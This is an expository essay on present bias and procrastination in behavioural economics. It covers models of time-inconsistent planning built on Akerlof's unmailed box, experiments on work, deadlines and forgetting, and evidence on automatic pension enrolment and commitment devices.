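Gravin, Immorlica and their co-authors point out that the damage in Akerlof's case grows only in proportion to the delay. Without the free shipment, waiting a year at $1 a day and then doing $100 of work costs $465, 4.65 times the minimum. In Kleinberg and Oren's worst case, a fan graph, waiting is free but the job gets harder by a constant factor each day. The person keeps waiting as long as that factor is below 1/β. With a bias of 2.5% and a job that grows by 2% a day, after a year she would do nearly 1,400 times the original work.

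Stated exactly, their theorem about large copies of Akerlof's problem applies to a large network with n nodes. If the ratio of actual to lowest possible cost exceeds λⁿ, for some fixed λ greater than 1, then the network contains a fan whose number of ribs is at least a fixed fraction of n. "Contains" means that one can produce the fan by ignoring the direction of the arrows, merging connected nodes and deleting the rest. The proof uses the fact that a single step can multiply the remaining cost by at most 1/β. To end up extremely far from the goal, the person must therefore pass through many levels of remaining cost, and at each level she passes by a separate way to finish, which forms one rib of the fan.

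Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, replaced this with an exact limit. If a network contains no fan with k ribs, the ratio is at most 1/β to the power k − 2, and some networks reach that limit. Someone with a 2.5% bias can therefore incur double the minimum cost only if the network contains a fan with at least 30 ribs. This is a precise version of Akerlof's claim that slight errors do great harm only through repetition. Not every fan is dangerous, because the costs on the arrows matter as well as the shape.

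The networks also show how removing an option can help. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with a β of one half who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing is worth 16. She puts off the first project twice, and in the last week she faces an effort of 9 for a reward that seems worth 8, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course. Tang and colleagues proved that choosing which options to remove is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

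### A bias that varies, and a task in pieces

In all of these models, a person has the same bias every day. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) instead draw the bias at random each day. In one example, a student has no bias with probability one third and otherwise feels today's effort as three times its actual size. Her homework becomes twice as hard each day. If the deadline is far off, she waits only two days on average, but her expected effort still grows exponentially with the time allowed because the rare long delays require so much effort.

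The box does not get harder to mail over time, so a varying bias would have done Akerlof far less harm. He would have mailed it on the first morning without bias. If one morning in three had been like that, he too would have waited two days on average and lost about $2. His bias may have varied, but the model explains eight months of delay only if the bias stayed above roughly 1% every morning.

Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, study how to divide a job into pieces. They find that if the job is on the route that takes the least total effort, each piece should be harder than the one before. If today's effort feels twice as great as it is to a person and the job has two pieces, the first should be a third of the work. She then behaves as if she exaggerated the effort of that job by only a third.

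They suggest that even mailing some books becomes easier when split into three errands: gathering them, packing them and driving to the post office. But their formula does not carry over directly to the box. In their model, someone who stops after the first piece and switches to another route loses the work she has done, which gives her a reason to continue. Akerlof's box would have stayed packed, so he could have packed it on Monday and then put off the post office. At a markup of 2.5%, he would still have started if each day's piece cost less than $40. If the post office had allowed the job to be split that way, three equal pieces on three days would have been enough.

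## Evidence on procrastination, deadlines and saving

Akerlof's evidence for his bias was his memory of how he felt each morning. An experimenter can look for the same bias in other people by asking them how much unpleasant work they want to do on a certain day, once in advance and again on that day. Someone who is time-consistent and has learned nothing new will give the same answer both times.

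### Work looks harder on the day

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger measured present bias in about 100 Berkeley students in *Working Over Time* (2015). The students divided dull computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. They chose once in advance and again on the earlier date, when they assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had planned. In the β–δ model, this corresponds to a β of roughly 0.9 for work. When the students divided payments of money instead, β was about 0.97, close to the value of 1 that means no bias.

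Choices about work test Akerlof's model better than choices about money. A student who receives $20 today need not spend it today, so her choices about money may reveal little about how she weighs pleasure and effort. But she has to do transcription work on the day it is scheduled. A β of 0.9 corresponds to a salience markup of about 11%, and in the box example any markup over 1% was enough to delay sending the box for months.

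Students might also change their minds because they regularly underestimate how busy next week will be. Such a student would cut her work when the week came even if she gave the present no extra weight.

Augenblick and Matthew Rabin also tested foresight in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Their 100 participants chose how many transcriptions to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when those dates came. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of about 0.83, and showed little or no awareness of this bias in their predictions. Akerlof's model depends on both the bias and the lack of awareness, since a person who foresaw the bias would have mailed the box within days.

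Earlier support for changing preferences came mostly from choices about money. Many people prefer $100 now to $200 in two years, yet don't prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. Economists took these reversals as evidence for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount an extra day's delay less when it is further in the future. The β–δ model is a simple version. Rubinstein (2003) objected in *“Economics and Psychology”?* that the same kind of experiment could also refute hyperbolic discounting.

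He asked each of 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton one of two questions. Some chose between $467 in June 2004 and $607.07 exactly a year later, and 55% of them chose to wait. The others chose between $467 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and only 46% of them chose to wait. The year's wait pays slightly over 38 cents a day. A hyperbolic discounter minds the last day of that year least, so if she accepts the year's wait, she should gladly wait that last day for 39 cents. If the students were hyperbolic discounters, at least 55% should therefore have waited in the second case.

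In another of Rubinstein's experiments, 54% of students would give up $3 to receive a single payment of $1,000 a month early. Only 34% would give up $3 on each of four such payments to receive them all a month early, although anyone who accepts the first trade should accept the second. He suggested that people comparing two options look for a feature that is nearly the same in both and ignore it. They would therefore ignore the difference between $467 and $467.39 and choose by date.

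This objection is serious for the formula but less so for the box. None of these questions offered money today, and ordinary exponential discounting would fail the same tests. Rubinstein accepted that people treat the present specially, which is all that Akerlof's model requires. His similarity rule might even explain the transcription results, since "today" differs from "next week" more obviously than one future week differs from another.

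### What completion dates can reveal

It is harder to show that this bias makes people late in ordinary life, because the obvious evidence is when they finish things, and people who wait for good reasons can finish on the same dates.

*Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) gives an example of this difficulty. A task takes an hour, the value of that hour varies randomly from day to day between $0 and $40, and each day the task remains undone costs $5. Laibson's formula implies that a sophisticated person with a β of 0.7 does the task on the first day when the hour is worth less than about $14.70, so she has a 37% chance of doing it on any given day. A time-consistent person who lost only $2.69 a day would use the same cut-off, so an observer who knew their completion dates, but not what delay cost them, could not tell the two apart. A naive person with the same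 β would have almost the same daily chance, 35%.

Hyndman and Bisin (2020), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, show more generally that sophisticated people behave as if they were time-consistent but had a smaller reward for finishing. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that if the costs of a task vary at random in the same way each day, anyone who has not yet done it becomes more likely to do so as a deadline approaches. The paper also proves that any such pattern is consistent with any degree of present bias, including none, for a suitable distribution of costs, so a rush before the deadline is not by itself evidence of procrastination.

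Seung-Keun Martinez, Stephan Meier and Sprenger tried to avoid the problem in *Procrastination in the Field* (2023), using data on about 22,000 low-income tax filers in the United States. They compared the actual filing dates with estimates of when exponential discounters would have filed. The dates differed substantially, especially near the deadline, and a model with present bias fitted the actual dates better. That model also better predicted how filing dates responded to the government's 2008 stimulus payments.

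Their benchmark depends on assumptions about how filing costs vary, and Heidhues and Strack showed that these assumptions are decisive. A separate experiment with about 1,100 filers is more persuasive, because those who showed more present bias in the experiment also departed more from the exponential benchmark when they filed.

### Forgetting

People may also fail to finish a task because they forget it. In *Forgetting We Forget* (2011), Keith Ericson tested whether people foresee this. Participants could choose a smaller payment that would come automatically or a larger one that they had to remember to claim months later. Their choices implied that they expected to claim the larger payment 76% of the time, but only 53% did so.

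Forgetting can look like procrastination. Suppose a time-consistent person has good reason to wait ten days before doing a job, and has a 2% chance each day of forgetting it for good. She then has an 18% chance of never doing it. A shorter deadline might get the job done more often because she would have less time to forget. So a deadline that works doesn't prove that present bias caused the delay.

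Reminders could help separate the two explanations. People who had forgotten the task should act soon after a reminder, whereas someone who thinks about the task every morning learns nothing from it. The test is imperfect because a reminder may also make the task's benefit more vivid. In Ericson's (2014) *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, people can both forget and procrastinate, and present-biased people may also put off setting up a reminder. They may procrastinate more if they expect a reminder later, since they are then less likely to forget.

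Forgetting is a poor explanation for the box. Akerlof recalled deciding about it every morning.

### Deadlines

Nobody had to mail the box if Akerlof left it too long. In the lecture he compared it to a referee's report that an editor, tired of waiting, angrily sends to someone else. He then extended the model to tasks that must be finished by a date, such as a student's term paper. There the cost of procrastination is an all-nighter. (*Akerlof on Procrastination* retorts that the paper may be better as a result.)

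When people can divide a task freely, it takes a strong bias to produce anything like an all-nighter. Suppose a student has 40 hours of work due in ten days, and the burden of a day's work rises with the square of the hours. If she is time-consistent, she works four hours a day. If she is naive and has a markup of 2.5%, she works 3.9 hours on the first day and 4.2 on the last. The same bias that kept the box at home for 265 days moves only about twelve minutes of work to the final day. With a markup of 50%, she works 2.8 hours on the first day and 7.9 on the last.

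Intermediate deadlines should help a student like this by making her start earlier. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested them in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In their first study, executive MBA students had to write three papers during a 14-week course and lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. Of those free to choose their own deadlines, 73% set at least one before the end of the course. In the second study, participants proofread three texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day of delay. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that imposed deadlines worked better than self-imposed ones, which worked better than none.

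Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, got a much less favourable result. They offered 74 students in Santa Barbara $95 for 75 hours of monitored study in a library over five weeks. One group could study whenever it liked. The other also had to keep up with a minimum of 12 hours a week, and anyone who fell behind lost the whole payment. Of the students with weekly requirements, 39.5% finished, compared with 61.1% of those without. With so few students, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

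Burger and colleagues then checked how many of the 36 students in the free group would have met the weekly requirements anyway. Fourteen would have, or 38.9%, almost the same as the share that succeeded under the requirements. The weekly rule would have disqualified another eight who fell behind at some point but still finished the 75 hours. The requirements also seem to have discouraged some students from starting, since nine of the 38 who faced them never logged an hour, compared with two of the 36 in the free group.

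The students who finished studied about 15 hours a week throughout, on average, rather than leaving the work until late, although 11 of the 37 did at least half their hours in the last two weeks. They averaged 3.2 hours on Mondays and only one on Fridays. If studying is harder on some days than others, flexibility is valuable and some waiting is sensible.

Burger and colleagues also asked 69 other students how they would spread the same 75 hours. On average, they wanted a roughly even spread but expected to do 13.6 hours in the first week and 18.9 in the last. These students anticipated some delay, unlike Augenblick and Rabin's participants. People may find it easier to predict that they will put off work in general than to predict that they will do so on a particular day.

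In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) gave 278 students at New York University long lists of words to put in alphabetical order. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. A student who missed the deadline for a list earned nothing for it.

| Share of lists completed | One list | Three lists |
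|---|---|---|
| No intermediate deadlines | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Deadlines imposed by the experimenters | not tested | 40.6% |
| Students free to set their own deadlines | 57.1% | 36.8% |

Many students wanted deadlines. Among students who were free to set them, nearly a third of those with one list did so, as did between a third and three-fifths of those with three lists, depending on the session. But with three lists, students who were free to set deadlines completed significantly fewer lists than students who had no deadlines. With one list, the difference was not statistically significant.

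Bisin and Hyndman attribute the failures partly to overconfidence. Students often started close to the deadline, made a mistake in the list and had no time to correct it. Those who gave up on one list usually abandoned the rest. A deadline gave students more chances to fail this way.

Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and classified the 42% who seemed more likely than not to do so as present-biased. These students finished later than the others with one list, but not with three. The researchers take this as a sign that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves. The classification is open to doubt because students who set deadlines also had more assignments and spent more time socialising, so some of the delay may reflect busier lives.

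The results conflict with Ariely and Wertenbroch's partly because the penalties differed. Their students lost 1% of a grade for a late paper, whereas late students in the other two experiments lost the whole payment. The evidence in favour of deadlines is also weaker than it first looks. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from the first study and found a significant gain in final grades, which included other work, but not in grades on the three papers themselves. In the second study, the proofreaders did better with deadlines but disliked the task more. Mild deadlines may improve the timing of work that people will finish anyway, but the experiments give little reason to expect that strict deadlines will get more work done.

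### From compulsory pensions to automatic enrolment

Akerlof returned to saving in his Nobel lecture, *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior* (2001), ten years after he suggested compulsory pensions. He again distinguished between what people maximise and their welfare, this time using the example of the legendary lemmings that march into the sea. He argued that people put off saving because spending now is more vivid to them than spending later.

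It is harder to tell how many people save too little. Akerlof discusses a study by Eric Engen, William Gale and Cori Uccello, who compared the wealth of American households with the amounts that a model of optimal saving would recommend. With homes included and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, 60.5% of households had more than the median recommended amount. With homes excluded and no discounting, only 29.9% of households near retirement did. Akerlof preferred the second calculation, partly because he thought retired people should not have to sell their homes. He found better evidence of undersaving in the sharp fall in people's spending when they retire.

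If workers stay out of a pension plan because they put off signing up, their employer can enrol them automatically and let them opt out. This is much milder than compulsion, because a time-consistent worker who does not want to save loses only the time it takes to opt out.

A chart in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), tracks new employees at a firm that introduced automatic enrolment. Among those hired before the change, about 55% had joined the retirement savings plan by their second month and 80% by their twentieth. Participation was considerably higher among those hired afterwards. The slow rise in the first group would make sense if many workers meant to join but put it off, though some may have had good reasons to wait.

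Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan that uses present bias to increase saving. Workers agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises, so they give up nothing today. Akerlof reports that the average saving rate rose from 4.4% to 8.7% in the firm that first tried the plan. He notes that dislike of losses could also explain the increase, because a worker who saves only part of a rise doesn't see her take-home pay fall.

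The long-run effects are smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms' 401(k) plans, the standard workplace pension accounts in the United States. After allowing for what workers did later, they found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Automatic escalation, which raises a worker's contribution each year unless she opts out, added 0.3% of income.

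Workers often leave a firm before they have earned the right to keep all of its matching contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they go. Only 40% of those due for automatic escalation accepted the first increase. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* compared workers hired before and after firms introduced automatic enrolment and escalation together. The gap in saving between the two groups was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions and 0.8% based on actual behaviour.

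Joining a pension plan is like mailing the box, since a worker has to do it only once. A default enrols her automatically, but it doesn't stop her from spending the money when she changes jobs. Present bias could explain such withdrawals, but so could a real need for cash between jobs, and data on total withdrawals are not enough to distinguish the two. Governments have meanwhile moved closer to Akerlof's position. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* explains that a 2022 US law requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol workers automatically and raise their contributions by default.

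### Why people seldom buy commitment

Few people are willing to pay for commitment devices, though they should be if they know that they procrastinate. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment, 59% of students chose to bind themselves to their earlier plan when it was free, but few did when they had to pay.

Laibson argues that commitment often leaves even someone who understands her bias worse off. In his example of the task that costs between $0 and $40, a time-consistent person can expect a total cost of $15, counting her effort and the daily losses. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.7 can expect about $16. Her bias costs her only about a dollar, because she still waits for a day when the task costs fairly little and doesn't wait long. If she commits herself to doing the task tomorrow, she can expect to pay $20, since the task may cost a lot that day.

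Commitment is more attractive when costs vary less, as they did for the box, but a naive person still sees no use for it. Partial naivety also reduces demand for commitment, and in Laibson's calculations a $5 fee eliminates most of the remaining demand.

Laibson took up the same puzzle in his Ely lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), 27 years after Akerlof's. He could name only a few commitment devices that people buy for their own sake and that behavioural economists did not invent, among them website-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Yet firms and universities routinely impose deadlines, progress reports and compulsory attendance, much as Akerlof had said managers should. They seldom advertise these rules, and the people who join do not ask for them.

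Laibson's explanation is that people judge an employer by how well its existing workers have done. If deadlines make workers more productive, a firm that sets them can pay more and attract recruits. A naive recruit can therefore get the deadlines she needs without suspecting that she would procrastinate.
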